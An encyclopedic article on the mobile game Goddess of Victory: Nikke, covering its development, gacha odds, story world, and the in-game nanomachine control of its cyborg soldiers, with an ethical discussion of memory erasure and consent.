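# Goddess of Victory: Nikke and its soldiers with human brains in machine bodies

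## The game, its makers and its world

*Goddess of Victory: Nikke* is a free-to-play shooter and role-playing game from the South Korean studio Shift Up. Level Infinite, a publishing label of the Chinese company Tencent, has run it since November 2022. In its story, machines called Raptures have overrun the surface of the Earth, and the surviving humans live in an underground city, the Ark. The Ark sends soldiers called Nikkes to retake the surface. A Nikke is a woman with a human brain in a manufactured body, and she must obey her Commander, the human officer the player controls.

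Nikkes are therefore human minds in machine bodies, not artificial intelligences, and "cyborg" would be more exact than the usual descriptions. The current App Store listing, *GODDESS OF VICTORY*, calls them "artificially created soldiers", and the Korean reporter 곽 (2026), in *시프트업 '승리의 여신*, calls them combat androids. According to the fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia, ordinary humans donate the brains, and the process erases most of the donor's memories. The fan-written character summaries in TV Tropes' *Goddess of Victory* give some of the earliest Nikkes detailed human pasts: one was an ace pilot, one a wealthy politician's daughter, one a vagrant, and one had been raised to become the next Pope.

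### How Shift Up made the game

Kim Hyung-tae founded Shift Up in 2013, after working as art director of the online game *Blade & Soul* at the Korean company NCSoft. The studio has put art first in its projects since then. In its first game, *Destiny Child* (2016), players already got characters by random draw. Shift Up began work on *Nikke* in 2017 or 2018, when it picked the idea for the game in an internal planning competition. Kim produced the game and worked on its illustrations, and Yoo Hyung-seok is its director.

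The team first planned to show the battles from the soldier's point of view. It later moved the view behind the characters, so the player spends every battle looking at the backs of the women under his command. The shooter series *Gears of War* inspired their fighting poses. Kim told IGN Japan that the battlefield uses full-sized figures rather than squat cartoon ones to make them more sexually appealing.

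Shift Up showed *Nikke* in April 2019, alongside the action game it later named *Stellar Blade*, and aimed to release it in 2020 but missed that date by two years. The phone version came out on 4 November 2022 and the Windows version on 15 February 2023, according to *『勝利の女神：NIKKE』がサービス開始した日* (堤教授, 2026), an anniversary piece for the Japanese magazine Famitsu. A version for mainland China followed on 22 May 2025. Tencent also owns a large part of Shift Up, with about 35 percent after the studio's stock market listing in 2024, compared with 39 percent for Kim.

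### Play, and the draw for characters

In battle, up to five Nikkes stand in a row, each behind cover. The player controls one Nikke's aim at a time and can switch quickly to another, or leave the fight to an automatic mode. A Nikke reloads when she ducks. Each has her own gun and one of five elements, which determines the enemies she is strong or weak against. As the squad does damage, it builds up to special attacks called Bursts, which run through three stages. The third stage strengthens everyone for a short time. Waves of small Raptures usually come before a large one.

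The story unfolds between battles in numbered chapters of dialogue, and Nikkes also write to the Commander through an in-game messaging app. Much of the plot appears outside the chapters, in events that run for a few weeks and later go into an archive. Prydwen's *About NIKKE*, a fan guide, says the daily tasks take around 20 minutes. It classes the game as an "idle" game, in which a player who gets stuck mostly has to wait for upgrade materials to accumulate.

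Players get new characters from a gacha, a system of random draws. They pay for each draw with in-game currency, which they earn by playing or buy with real money. Nikkes come in three grades of rarity, which from highest to lowest are SSR, SR and R. nikke.gg's *NIKKE Gacha Probability Explained* lists the chances per draw as 4 percent for an SSR, 43 percent for an SR and 53 percent for an R.

A separate draw, Special Recruit, favours one promoted character. GamerBraves reported that it arrived in an update on 10 November 2022, six days after launch, with the character Helm at a rate of 2 percent, which remains the normal rate for a promoted SSR. Pilgrims, the Nikkes who live on the surface independent of the Ark, are rarer. In 2024 TV Tropes listed a rate of 1 percent for a promoted Pilgrim and 0.5 percent for all Pilgrims combined in the ordinary draw. In the summer of 2026, Inven Global's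 *Is Swimsuit Cinderella Better Than Rapi?* also listed 1 percent for a limited-time Pilgrim. All of these figures come from fan and enthusiast sites, though they have stayed consistent over two years.

A player who wants a promoted Pilgrim has a 1 percent chance of getting her on each draw. The odds do not improve after a run of misses, so the chance of still not having her after 100 draws is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. After 200 draws, it is about 13 percent. For a promoted character with a 2 percent rate, the chance is about 13 percent after 100 draws.

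Each draw on Special Recruit also gives the player one Gold Mileage Ticket, and 200 tickets can be exchanged for the promoted character. Unused tickets carry over to later promotions. Ordinary draws give a separate silver ticket. A player who starts with no gold tickets and stops at the first copy, whether drawn or exchanged for, therefore needs at most 200 draws and about 87 on average. Fans disagree over whether this counts as "pity", the genre's word for a guarantee after bad luck. The site nikke.gg uses the term, while Prydwen and *NIKKE topup gems*, from Loot and Waifus, insist that the game has no pity. They are all describing the same rule, under which the player has to make the exchange in a shop and receives nothing automatically.

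Further copies of the same Nikke raise her limits. Vortex Gaming advises players on a small budget to buy a single copy of each Pilgrim with 200 gold tickets and not to chase more. The App Store listing includes packs priced at up to $19.99 and a notice that the game contains loot boxes. Pilgrims, who answer to no one in the Ark, are the most expensive Nikkes to obtain because players cannot get them from the free draws earned through friends or put them on the wishlist that steers the ordinary draw.

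### The Ark and the people who run it

The story opens about a century into the war. According to nikkepedia's *ラプチャー*, a Japanese fan wiki's entry on the Raptures, humanity fought the first invasion with Nikkes, lost, and withdrew underground. The most famous of those early soldiers formed the Goddess Squad. Some of its survivors still roam the surface as Pilgrims, and the player learns about the first invasion mainly through their memories.

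The Central Government rules the Ark and holds supreme command over Commanders and all Nikkes except Pilgrims. In a scene about food, Anis, one of the player's first soldiers, explains that only three companies can build Nikkes and that they also divide the rest of the economy among themselves. Elysion handles military supplies, food and transport. Tetra Line handles entertainment, clothing and daily necessities, and Missilis Industry handles nearly everything else. Because people in the Ark depend on these companies for food and other necessities, they are poorly placed to object to how the companies make soldiers.

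Each company has its own character. Elysion, under Ingrid, values principles and order, according to Inven Global's *Tactical · Entertainment · Technology! The 3 Major Corporations of Nikke*, and trains its Nikkes along military lines. Missilis, under the domineering Syuen, has the most advanced technology. Tetra Line, under Mustang, treats combat as another form of entertainment. In the second chapter, Syuen claims that the heads of the three firms have the same authority as the government's Deputy Chiefs. Anis says that the government watches them closely. According to Moegirlpedia, finished Nikkes belong to the government, not to the company that built them. Nikkes also have non-combat jobs, such as working on building sites or conducting trains.

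The Ark's government can send offenders to a Rehabilitation Center or to the Outer Rim, a district sealed off from the rest of the city. Some outcasts there have formed armed groups that claim to fight for their own human rights. The Ark also makes it a crime to speak up for the rights of Nikkes.

The Commander does it anyway, in private. He graduated from the Military Academy one day before the story begins. Marian, a Nikke who serves with him at the start, dies early on. His squad, the Counters, consists of Rapi and Anis, and Neon joins a little later. In the eighth chapter another character, Andersen, tells him that no other Commander has survived several meetings with Chatterbox, a Rapture that can talk, and that the Commander was the first to make contact with both the Pilgrims and the Heretics. The Heretics are powerful former Nikkes who now fight for the Raptures.

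Rapi, his second-in-command, has the longest history of the three. She once belonged to Absolute, an elite Elysion squad, and the fan wiki at Fandom recounts a mission on which one of her explosives accidentally killed a human. Afterwards she was horrified that she had felt only annoyance at having to write a report. She had hoped to succeed her mentor, Red Hood of the Goddess Squad, but concluded that she had not become her successor. Later in the story, according to TV Tropes, Rapi uses her hidden powers for so long that Red Hood's mind takes over the body they share. Red Hood does not want to keep it. In chapter 26, after a last visit to her home town, she injects herself with a toxin that erases her and gives the body back to Rapi.

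### What the Raptures are

Raptures are machines that range from palm-sized to as large as a transport ship. Most have a glowing red core on the outside, which is their power source and weakest point. nikkepedia lists five size classes, which an enthusiast in the story first posted on a blog and the Central Government later adopted. Destroying a Rapture of the second-largest class, Lord, takes five ordinary squads. Ordinary forces may have no chance against one of the largest class, Tyrant, if it has the advantage.

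Raptures hunt humans by sound and heat but tend to attack Nikkes first, and some carry off a captured Nikke's head with the brain inside. The fan accounts differ on how much Raptures understand. According to Moegirlpedia, they can think but cannot speak, except for Chatterbox, which learned speech by studying Nikkes. nikkepedia describes the ordinary ones as mindless. It also says that Raptures, apart from some of the large models, can receive commands but cannot send any, which is why people in the Ark came to suspect that a ruler was giving the orders. The characters call this ruler the Queen.

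The origin of the Raptures is much less clear. The App Store listing refers to "alien forces", which is also what people believed during the first invasion. An older version of the listing gave the reason for the attack as unknown. An August 2026 version of nikkepedia still did not explain who built the Raptures or why they kill. It records two speculative theories, that they invaded from space or that they are weapons the three companies built and lost control of. If the second is true, the companies that build humanity's defenders are also responsible for the war.

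The best clue to the Raptures' origin is the orbital elevator, a structure that connects the ground with space. Witnesses saw Raptures near it in the first invasion, and in the event story *Red Ash*, the Goddess Squad finds an enormous Rapture core deep beneath it. nikke.gg's *The Lore That Changes Everything* takes the core as evidence against the simple alien explanation. The core's location is suggestive, but it could have arrived from above as easily as someone could have built it there.

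The Queen has since become central to the plot. Level Infinite's *HE FINAL BATTLE COMMENCES* (2025) announced "Goddess Fall", a third-anniversary event in which the Pilgrims fight her. On 29 October 2026, chapters 49 and 50 added the third operation to retake the surface. According to 上報's *《勝利女神：妮姬》四週年活動 11 月登陸台灣！華山特展 11/7、11/8 開跑* (2026), a Taiwanese preview of the update, the Queen has merged with the orbital elevator and attacks the Ark. In that form she is a boss called "Goddess of Victory", a title previously held by the Nikkes.

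In *The Final Stand Begins*, a preview on a small British blog, Allen (2026) calls the two chapters the conclusion of the Ark saga and promises the truth about the Queen. The Korean reporter 문 (2026) is more cautious in *레벨인피니트, '승리의 여신 니케' 출시 4주년 특별 방송 10월 24일 진행*, where he or she writes of a decisive turning point and still calls the Queen an unknown being. None of these previews explains where the Raptures came from, so the question was open at least until the update.

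The same update returned to Marian. An accompanying event, *MARIA-n*, covers her past and the secrets of certain research facilities. A new version of her, "Marian: Queen", joined the Special Recruit draw on the day the chapters appeared, and players could also get a white wedding dress costume for her.

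## How Nikkes are made and controlled, and how the controls fail

Marian's death in the first chapter and her later return both depend on NIMPH, the nanomachines in a Nikke's brain. The name stands for "Neuro-Implanted Machine for Protecting Human", where "Human" means the people around the Nikke. Through NIMPH the Ark can copy a Nikke's memories, delete them, write new ones and restrain her from disobeying or hurting anyone. The fullest account is nikkepedia's *NIMPH*, a fan summary of scenes from across the game. According to it, the technology is not top secret, but the Ark keeps it from the public and few people know the details. Anis and Neon, who both have NIMPH, learn that it exists only when another character, Exia, tells them.

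### From a human brain to a finished Nikke

The makers inject nanomachines called NIMPH while the brain is still in its human body, and the nanomachines copy every memory they find. The makers use the copy to find the woman's ideal image of herself, deep in her consciousness, and choose a body and abilities to match. A woman without a strong sense of self gets the mass-produced body that fits her most closely.

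The makers then write knowledge into the recruit's brain in "packs", which cover combat skills, facts about the Raptures and, for recruits who lack it, common sense. A girl who has never held a gun instantly learns basic tactics and how to survive on the surface. After this, surgeons remove the brain and transplant it into the new body.

Rapi became a Nikke without volunteering, unlike the usual picture of donors who give their brains. According to Fandom, she was an orphan who spent her childhood in a hospital bed, watching Nikkes on television. A clinical trial cured her, and the hospital discharged her into a city where she had nowhere to go. She wandered into a protest against discrimination against Nikkes, where government agents mistook her for a protester and shot her dead. She woke as a mass-produced Nikke with the serial number RR-15436, so the makers could evidently use the brain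 of someone who had just died. Her mass-produced body also fits nikkepedia's rule, since Fandom describes the young Rapi as not knowing her purpose.

All Nikkes are women because, according to a fan essay on nikke.gg, the makers first tried the procedure on both sexes and never succeeded with a man. Nobody in the story knows why. The essay also describes early models with missile launchers built into their bodies, whose human brains could not bear these weapons and broke down.

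Rapi explains the remedy to the Commander over dinner. Engineers gave up camera eyes, missile bays in the abdomen and boosters in the legs, though these were useful, which is why Nikkes carry guns in their hands. They also changed Nikkes' body fluid from green to red so that they appear to bleed like humans. A Nikke can run on her power core without food or sleep, but if she skips them she becomes aware of what she is. Belorta, another Nikke, needs three meals a day to feel normal, while Rapi manages on one every few days.

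When a Nikke's sense of herself differs too much from what she is, she undergoes a "Mind Switch" and her personality changes. Occasionally she forms a new personality and is otherwise well, but she usually goes insane. The Ark calls such Nikkes Irregulars and usually kills them. It can first try a "reboot", which wipes her memory as far back as necessary, though Rapi says this is unlikely to work. A Nikke's human appearance therefore helps the Ark control her, because a soldier who cannot forget that she is a machine soon becomes useless to it.

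### Storing, erasing and writing memories

NIMPH acts on a Nikke's neurons and keeps a copy of what they hold, so her memories can survive damage to her brain. Exia compares this storage function to saving a game. In Fandom's summary of Anis's personal story, she tells the Commander that his death would be worse than hers because she can be backed up as long as her head is intact. But according to nikkepedia's entry on cores, a Nikke whose core fails completely will suffer brain damage and die, so after severe damage her rescuers have to put her brain in a protective "brain shelter" until a new body is ready.

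Erasure can remove a single memory or all of them. The Ark uses it to remove battle trauma so that a Nikke can fight again, to protect secrets, and to punish. Some characters regard total erasure as equal to execution. According to nikkepedia, total erasure returns a Nikke to the state she was in just before she became one.

It is less clear how much of her human life a Nikke remembers after production. According to Moegirlpedia, production removes most of those memories. Nikke.gg's fan essay *The Bond System Is Morally Broken* describes a narrower policy of erasing memories of family. According to the essay, the Central Government made this standard because Nikkes do not age, and so many broke down or killed themselves after watching their relatives grow old and die. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with nikkepedia's, in which a total erasure returns a Nikke to the moment before production.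 That would restore her memories of her family unless someone deleted them again.

The third function, overwriting, installs the packs of knowledge and the two principles the whole system depends on: obey the Commander absolutely, and do not harm humans. The new memories stay in the woman's brain whether she wants them or not.

Storage has a further use. With a brain scan, the Ark can turn the stored copy into something an investigator can look at, which in principle leaves a Nikke unable to keep any secret from humans. In practice some stretches of memory turn into what the characters call black boxes, which a scan cannot read. nikkepedia gives three cases:

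- the memories that a Nikke called N102 has of one Christmas period
- the week that Rapi spent with her mentor Red Hood
- three separate black boxes in Modernia, the Heretic whom Marian becomes

Nikkepedia mentions only "specific conditions" for these failures, without naming them. NIMPH may lose control of the memories a Nikke cares about most. Rapi's week with her hero fits that explanation, but three cases are too few to establish it.

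The NIMPH nanomachines also seem to remain after a Nikke dies. Rapunzel, one of the surviving members of the Goddess Squad, travels the surface and draws golden particles from dead Nikkes into her rosary to carry their souls home. nikkepedia takes the particles to be NIMPH. In another scene, Material H absorbs 18 Nikkes in a laboratory accident and gains 378 grams, or 21 grams for each Nikke. A character named Leviathan later suggests that this is the weight of NIMPH. The number is almost certainly a reference to Duncan MacDougall, an American doctor who weighed dying patients in the early twentieth century and announced that the soul weighs 21 grams.

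### How far the two rules bind

Moegirlpedia describes both rules as absolute, even when a Nikke's own life is in danger, but the characters' behaviour is much less consistent.

Before the story begins, Anis was notorious for talking back to her officers and ignoring their orders, and Rapi was also known for insubordination. According to nikkepedia, Nikkes keep some free will and sometimes act against orders, which is one of the reasons their memories are erased. The obedience written into them seems to be a strong pressure rather than complete control, since the Ark still has to threaten and punish Nikkes who disobey.

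Rapi's explanation of her duties also suggests that NIMPH alone cannot make a Nikke protect her Commander, since the Ark relies on rules and punishment as well. She tells the Commander that a Nikke may use her own judgment, but his orders come first. A Nikke must also keep him safe, and her kit includes a defibrillator and supplies to stop bleeding. If he is hurt or dies in battle, the Ark punishes her, unless he took his own life. That exception spared Rapi and Anis after their previous officer charged a Rapture with a gun that did it no damage.

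Nikkepedia cites Rupee and Crow as proof that the rule against harming humans affects each Nikke differently. Rupee cannot shake off a stalker who grabs her by the arm. Crow cannot fire directly at a human, but she can try to kill one by bouncing a bullet off something else. Ingrid, the head of Elysion, supposes that Crow controls her NIMPH by force of will.

That may be right, but the two cases are not a fair comparison. Rupee would have to use force on the man directly, which Crow cannot do either. Perhaps the rule blocks direct attacks on a human body but does not block indirect harm. Rapi's accidental killing of a human with an explosive would also fit this explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether Rupee could harm a human with a ricochet, or whether Crow could pull her arm away from a stalker.

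People in authority can also lift the rule. Nikke.gg's essay on the Bond system describes how, in chapter 29, a Nikke called Fragile asks to have her "Limiter" disabled. This is the essay's name for the part of NIMPH that restrains her. Her official reason is that she may have to amputate the limbs of infected team members against their will, but she is actually hunting a traitor and is prepared to kill. The episode implies that the Limiter makes no exception for life-saving surgery, and that a plausible story is enough to have it disabled.

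The people who run the system would have trouble predicting any of this, because they know little about who invented NIMPH or how it works. A character named Cecil calls it a risky technology that they use for convenience without really understanding it.

### Corruption

The Raptures can also take control of a Nikke, by a method called Corruption. The game traces its discovery through a series of documents left behind by Red Shoes, which Nikke Explorer's *Corruption Report* reproduces. According to the Pixiv Encyclopedia, she was a priest and chief researcher for a religious organisation, the V.T.C., and is the main antagonist of the event story *Old Tales*.

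The first report describes Corruption as a Rapture invention that briefly paralyses a Nikke. Corruption does not spread between Nikkes and its effects are mild, so the report rates the risk as low, but warns that even a moment's paralysis can be fatal in battle. By the second report, the researchers know that a certain Rapture causes Corruption by driving tentacles into the Nikke's body. They then autopsy a Nikke in that state and find only the wounds. The third report therefore suggests that the cause may be a microorganism or virus, and recommends searching only among viruses because Nikkes are mechanical.

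The fourth report overturns the diagnosis of paralysis. Corruption instead sends NIMPH a forced command to cease all action. The report calls this a "killswitch" and notes a partial connection to spoken commands. It adds that the Raptures might be able to implant other orders, although no one had yet seen them do so. By the sixth report, antidotes and vaccine programs have all failed. NIMPH's own defences still stop the attack within a short time, and the researchers suspend work on a treatment until they know more about NIMPH. That decision looks terrible in hindsight, because the Raptures did prove able to implant other orders, as the fourth report had suggested they might.

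By the time of the main story, Raptures can do far more than make a Nikke stop. They feed code into NIMPH, the device the Ark installed to make its soldiers obey, and NIMPH forces the commands on her brain. The attack cannot work on a Nikke without NIMPH. According to Moegirlpedia, the Heretics also stem from this weakness, because the Raptures used NIMPH to brainwash missing Nikkes after its secrets leaked.

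Once Corruption reaches a Nikke's brain, the Ark considers her beyond recovery and has her killed. Rapi saw this happen to her friend Rio. Another squadmate, Wendi, had to kill Rio, and then killed herself. If Corruption is caught early, erasing the Nikke's memories may save her, but according to nikkepedia she also loses all her combat experience. Nikkepedia does not explain why a stored copy could not restore that experience. One possible reason is that the copy is in the same nanomachines that the Raptures have attacked.

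The remaining cure is Unchained, a substance that destroys NIMPH. It ends the Corruption and leaves the Raptures no NIMPH to attack later. It also ends the enforced obedience, so the soldier recovers but the Ark can no longer control her or back up, scan or erase her memories. This is a serious loss for the Ark but may be the best thing that could happen to the soldier, even though she gives up the memory backup that Anis relies on.

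nikkepedia lists several Nikkes who have lived without NIMPH. Laplace, Drake and Maxwell, who fight together, all fell to Corruption once and lost their NIMPH to Unchained. Yuni took a dose from the Commander and shot it into herself, and later had NIMPH put back. Surgeons removed Mihara's because it was getting in the way of an emergency operation on her head, then refitted it. Freedom from NIMPH is evidently not permanent if the Ark can get a Nikke back onto an operating table.

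Rapi is also on the list. Nobody knows when she was exposed to Unchained, but nikkepedia points to a scene in chapter 4 where she touches the Commander's blood while trying to stop his bleeding, which suggests that his blood carries the substance. If she was exposed then, Rapi, the most dutiful soldier in his squad, has followed him for nearly the whole story without any mental control compelling her to.

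Scarlet, a Pilgrim, is not on the list, although Nikke.gg's essay counts Pilgrims as Nikkes without an active Limiter. Both accounts can be true if a Nikke can have NIMPH in her brain with its restraints off. But her independence would be precarious, because a Rapture could still use the nanomachines.

### Marian

The game shows all this in its first hour, before explaining any of it. Marian is the first Nikke the player meets, and she helps throughout the tutorial, according to Siliconera's *Next Goddess of Victory*. The Commander's transport goes down on the way to his first mission. He and Marian reach Rapi and Anis in the middle of a fight, just after their officer has died, and he takes command of the group.

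Later in the mission, Rapi turns her gun on Marian. The transport had crashed because explosives meant for the mission went off inside it, not because a Rapture shot it down. Marian had been under Corruption since before the squad set out, yet she fought beside the Commander and helped him, so Corruption can hide behind normal behaviour. It had also overridden the rule against harming humans, because the Commander was on board when the charges exploded.

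A huge Rapture called Black Smith then captures Marian. Rapi and Anis attack it on the Commander's order and win against the odds, but by then Marian's Corruption is irreversible. Rapi hands the Commander a pistol and asks him to shoot Marian, because neither she nor Anis can fire on another Nikke. Fandom's summary doesn't explain why they can't. The two rules protect humans, and Wendi killed Rio, so the reason may have more to do with Rapi and Anis themselves than with NIMPH.

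He does not do it alone. Marian's own mind comes back for a moment and she helps him pull the trigger.

On the way home, Rapi wonders how Corruption reached Marian inside the Ark. In the early reports, a Rapture had to pierce a Nikke's body with its tentacles, and the Ark is supposed to be the one place where no Rapture can reach her. Either the method has changed or someone in the city was involved.

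The second is how Marian managed to resist. Rapi suggests that Marian's instruction to protect her Commander briefly overrode the Corruption when his life was in danger. This is plausible if the instruction is stored in the brain itself and not only in the nanomachines that the Raptures had taken over. But it would make Marian's last act a matter of obedience. The scene works just as well if she chose to save him, and nothing in Fandom's account rules that out.

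Nikke.gg's *Modernia Lore and Bond Story* describes Marian's return. A Heretic appears in chapter 6, the squad learns in chapter 7 that she is Marian, and after chapter 13 she joins them under the name Modernia. According to the essay on the Bond system, the Raptures' side had wiped her memory completely and nearly destroyed and rebuilt her brain. She can barely speak when she comes back, and Rapi, Anis and Neon spend days teaching her to read simple words, count and say sorry. She cannot pronounce Anis's name and calls Neon "Firepower", but when the Commander asks who he is, she immediately answers "Commander".

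Some of her memory of him had therefore survived, and the essay suggests that it lies somewhere NIMPH cannot reach. Her three black boxes are an obvious possibility, but nikkepedia does not describe their contents. As with Rapi, her NIMPH is now gone, the date it disappeared is unknown, and nikkepedia notes that she has touched the Commander's blood.

This leaves the Ark with a Heretic in its midst whom it cannot command and, at first, cannot examine. Needles do not pierce her skin, samples of her hair and saliva evaporate, and her X-rays come out white. Ingrid considers drilling into her with a laser, decides it is too risky, and asks the Commander to take good care of her.

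The needles turn out to have failed because Modernia hates needles and was resisting them. Once she agrees to the injection, the examination succeeds. It shows, among other things, that the materials of Nikkes and Raptures are perfectly compatible. Ingrid orders everyone to delete the results and forget them because they are too dangerous for the Ark. Later, over tea, Modernia asks the Commander what he would have done if she had not pulled the trigger for him.

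## Memory, legal status and the player's authority over the Nikkes

Modernia can ask the Commander such a question because he treats her as a person, although under the Ark's rules she is a weapon and government property. According to Moegirlpedia, Nikkes lack the rights of ordinary humans, whether they fight or do civilian jobs.

Rapi's personal story, summarised on Fandom, shows how this works day to day. The office where Commanders collect their pay normally keeps Nikkes out because they might see their officers behaving badly. The Commander goes in alone and overhears another officer complaining about the small fee for a transport job in which two Nikkes were lost. The clerk replies that success depends on a Commander's abilities. Nobody in the scene suggests a penalty for losing them, whereas a Nikke whose Commander dies in battle can expect punishment.

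Afterwards the Commander and Rapi try to buy presents for the squad. The shopkeeper, like those at other shops, refuses to sell to Nikkes. She thinks that Nikkes who are treated as human will want rights, commit crimes and carry out terror attacks. The Commander scolds her, but Rapi only wants to leave. Rapi tells him that Nikkes are not living beings and so have no lives to risk, and that even if they had, those lives would be worth less than a human's.

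The Commander keeps his views private because advocating Nikkes' rights is illegal, as mentioned in chapter 16. His training should have prevented him from having those views. Rapi describes the Military Academy's course as a year of brainwashing, in which cadets learn that Nikkes are their tools for saving humanity.

The companies also experiment on Nikkes. According to TV Tropes, researchers at Missilis infect them with diseases to find cures for humans, and a school for Nikkes sets exams that can kill the students. Crow was a human terrorist from the Outer Rim until the Ark converted her into a Nikke as a punishment. She later organises a Rapture invasion of the city. The Ark locks her up to await sentence, as it would a human criminal, but also hands her to researchers who want to know how she resists NIMPH. So the Ark holds a Nikke responsible for her actions but gives her none of the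 protections that usually go with responsibility.

### Erasure as death

Rapi is nearly discarded early in the story. Dorigaya van Randen quotes the scene in *Toy Soldiers at Your Mercy* (2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University. Rapi explains that memory erasure returns a Nikke to the state she was in "fresh off the assembly line", with no memories, though Rapi has heard that combat data usually survives. When the procedure fails on Rapi, she expects the Ark to try once more. Anis adds that the Ark will discard her if the second attempt fails, and Rapi confirms that the policy has no exceptions. Anis then reminds the Commander that the final decision is his. He evidently does not have Rapi discarded, since she remains his second-in-command.

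The cause of the failure is unclear. A missing NIMPH would explain it, but the scene seems to come before chapter 4, where nikkepedia finds the first sign that Rapi touched Unchained. Another possible cause is the week with Red Hood that no scan can read.

The character Shifty says any assembly line can produce Nikkes very quickly from minimal materials. She leaves out the human brain, which no assembly line can make. According to nikkepedia, the brain is a Nikke's only original part, which is why some characters regard total erasure as execution.

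A Nikke's brain is still alive after an erasure, so that argument works only if her memories are what make the brain hers. The Ark can treat erasure as maintenance because the soldier still functions afterwards, but she no longer remembers anyone she has met since production.

Trony, a Missilis engineer, has shut herself in her room since learning the truth about the Ark's seemingly infinite energy supply, and Missilis threatens to wipe her memory for insubordination. TV Tropes calls the wipe "functionally tantamount to death" and describes her as resigned to it, hoping it will erase her pain. Her friend Elegg has to coax her back to work before the company carries out the threat.

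Two other cases suggest that erasure is not the same as death. The Commander remembers only his birth in the Ark and his time at the academy. According to Fandom, his squad guesses that a medical procedure or an accident caused the memory loss. They talk about it as a gap in his life, not as the death of an earlier man. Modernia still recognised him after her erasure, so some part of Marian survived. Total erasure may therefore be less than death, but it still destroys most of the life a Nikke has made, and someone else decides when it happens.

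Anne, a test subject at Missilis, repeatedly loses her memory and relies on a notebook to remember things. Researchers alter the notebook between memory wipes, and one of them doesn't understand why anyone would object.

Liter, a mechanic who looks like a child, is prepared to die because, in van Randen's summary, she does not believe in Nikkes living for ever. She does not think the unlimited life that the Ark gives its soldiers benefits them, though nikkepedia points out that turning a scientist into a Nikke could keep her knowledge available almost indefinitely.

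### Family memories and the 21 grams

The Central Government reportedly has a rule that Nikkes' memories of their families be erased, to spare them the grief of outliving their relatives. Nikke.gg's essay on the Bond system adds that the rule also guards against family attachments that might divide a soldier's loyalty. Erasing a woman's memories to spare her grief could pass for medical care, though she has no say in it. Doing it to secure her loyalty is a means of control, and that motive would apply even if she could bear the grief.

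The evidence that the rule exists is weak. A second essay describes it, but it is on the same site and so is hardly independent confirmation. Van Randen writes that the Ark often uses erasure to cut family ties, but the script lines she quotes concern erasure in general and do not mention relatives.

Several characters also remember more than the rule should allow. In TV Tropes' summaries, Anis recalls that as a human she did not care about women and children becoming Nikkes, and she thinks she deserved her own conversion. Trony remembers her childhood dream of seeing the real sky. A rule that erased only memories of relatives could have left these intact. Diesel, a train conductor, is harder to explain. When Crow tells her that she planned the bombing that killed Diesel's younger brother, Diesel nearly kills Crow, which makes little sense if Diesel had forgotten him. If the rule is real,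 the Ark either makes exceptions or applies it badly.

If total erasure takes a Nikke back to the day she left the factory, as Rapi's phrase about the assembly line suggests, it need not restore her memories of her family, because the makers would already have removed them. The wiki nikkepedia calls the restored state "rollout", which normally means that same day, but explains it as the moment just before she became a Nikke.

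The 21 grams that Material H gained from each Nikke point to a more hopeful view of what she is. nikkepedia adds a telling detail about Duncan MacDougall, the doctor behind the number. He also weighed 15 dogs as they died, found no change, and concluded that only humans have souls. If Shift Up took the figure from him, it puts Nikkes on the human side of his line. (MacDougall's result was worthless as science. Other researchers could not reproduce it, and the usual explanation today is evaporating water.)

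Leviathan suggests that the 21 grams are the weight of NIMPH, which would mean that a Nikke's soul is also what controls her. Rapunzel gathers what seem to be NIMPH particles to carry souls home, which fits the idea of the soul as a record of a life. But NIMPH cannot literally be the soul in the story, because Rapi and Modernia have none and nobody would say they lack souls.

### The choice over C-1002

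Shift Up gave players a choice about memory erasure in *OuteR: Automata*, a crossover with the Japanese action game *NieR: Automata* that ran in September 2023. In the original game, a machine called Pascal teaches the children of his village what fear is. During an attack, the children kill themselves out of fear. Pascal asks the android A2 to erase his memory or kill him, and the player can have her do either or walk away.

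The crossover repeats the choice with a Nikke who has done nothing wrong. C-1002 is a Product 12, one of Missilis's mass-produced models. According to GamerBraves, she has spent a week locked in a factory, watching Raptures kill women identical to her while the factory makes more. She has seen one of her new friends turn into a Rapture and cannot face going back to the Ark. In the last scene of the event's hard mode, the player can wipe her memory, kill her or let her go.

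If the player chooses to kill C-1002, the Commander instead tells her to carry on with her life, and she later dies because someone suspects her of being an Irregular. If he lets her go, she is found dead on the surface. GamerBraves nevertheless calls walking away the most human option, since humans cannot reset themselves and must live with what they remember. This argument is persuasive for Pascal, who after his reset sells the dead children's parts without knowing whose they are, but less so for C-1002, who does not get to live with her memories for long. A memory wipe might at least keep her alive, although GamerBraves considers Pascal's reset equivalent to killing him.

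In *NieR*, Pascal asks for either a memory wipe or death. The Commander's rank in *Nikke* already gives him power over C-1002's memory and life, so even letting her go is a decision he makes for her. She would need an Ark she could safely return to, which the player cannot choose.

### Nikkes outside the Ark's command

Pilgrims are not under that authority. The Central Government studies them, hoping to learn how to beat the Raptures. TV Tropes describes them as mostly solitary, each crossing the surface for her own reasons. Scarlet, for example, plants vegetable gardens as memorials on ground she has won back, and shares her apples. Van Randen describes Pilgrims as older models with limited space for memories, so they can still forget despite their freedom.

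The Ark justifies enforced obedience by the needs of the war. Most of the Nikkes who are free of it have kept fighting Raptures, and some are among the Ark's best allies, which weakens the case for compulsion. But they are a few exceptional veterans, and their example does not prove that thousands of ordinary recruits would do the same.

Nikke.gg's essay treats Pilgrims as a controlled comparison, because Scarlet has no active Limiter and still chooses to befriend the Commander. TV Tropes has similar examples. Dorothy, another Pilgrim, dislikes him at first and slowly softens. Nihilister, a Heretic, starts out wanting to kill him and ends up liking him.

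The Pilgrims show that a Nikke can grow fond of the Commander without having to obey him, but not that any particular soldier in the Ark has done so freely. The comparison is poorly controlled, because Pilgrims differ from Ark soldiers in age, experience and way of life as well as in their Limiters. Shift Up also wrote all of these characters for a game in which a character's affection is one of the rewards.

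### Affection and consent in the Bond system

Players collect that reward through the Bond system. According to Van Randen, the player may give Advice up to five times a day, each time in a short conversation about a small matter that suits the character. Gifts raise the Bond faster. As it rises, the player unlocks episodes of the Nikke's personal story and she becomes stronger in battle. Characters of R rarity, including the Product 12 model, have no Bond, so a player who has just agonised over C-1002 cannot get to know the Product 12 in their own squad.

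The case against these relationships starts from the premise that consent means something only if a person could have said no. A Nikke in the Ark must obey her Commander, who can decide whether she keeps her memories or even her life, so her agreement is poor evidence of what she wants. Nikke.gg's essay goes further and argues that the Limiter shapes the whole psychological setting in which her feelings develop, so even sincere warmth may not be freely chosen.

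The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. NIMPH leaves room for disobedience, as Anis showed with her earlier officers, and Rapi has heard only an unconfirmed rumour that anyone can turn a Nikke into a mindless servant. Rapi's feelings may well be her own. But threats can make consent worthless without changing anyone's feelings, so removing NIMPH would not settle the matter for Rapi, who would still face erasure or disposal under the Ark's policy.

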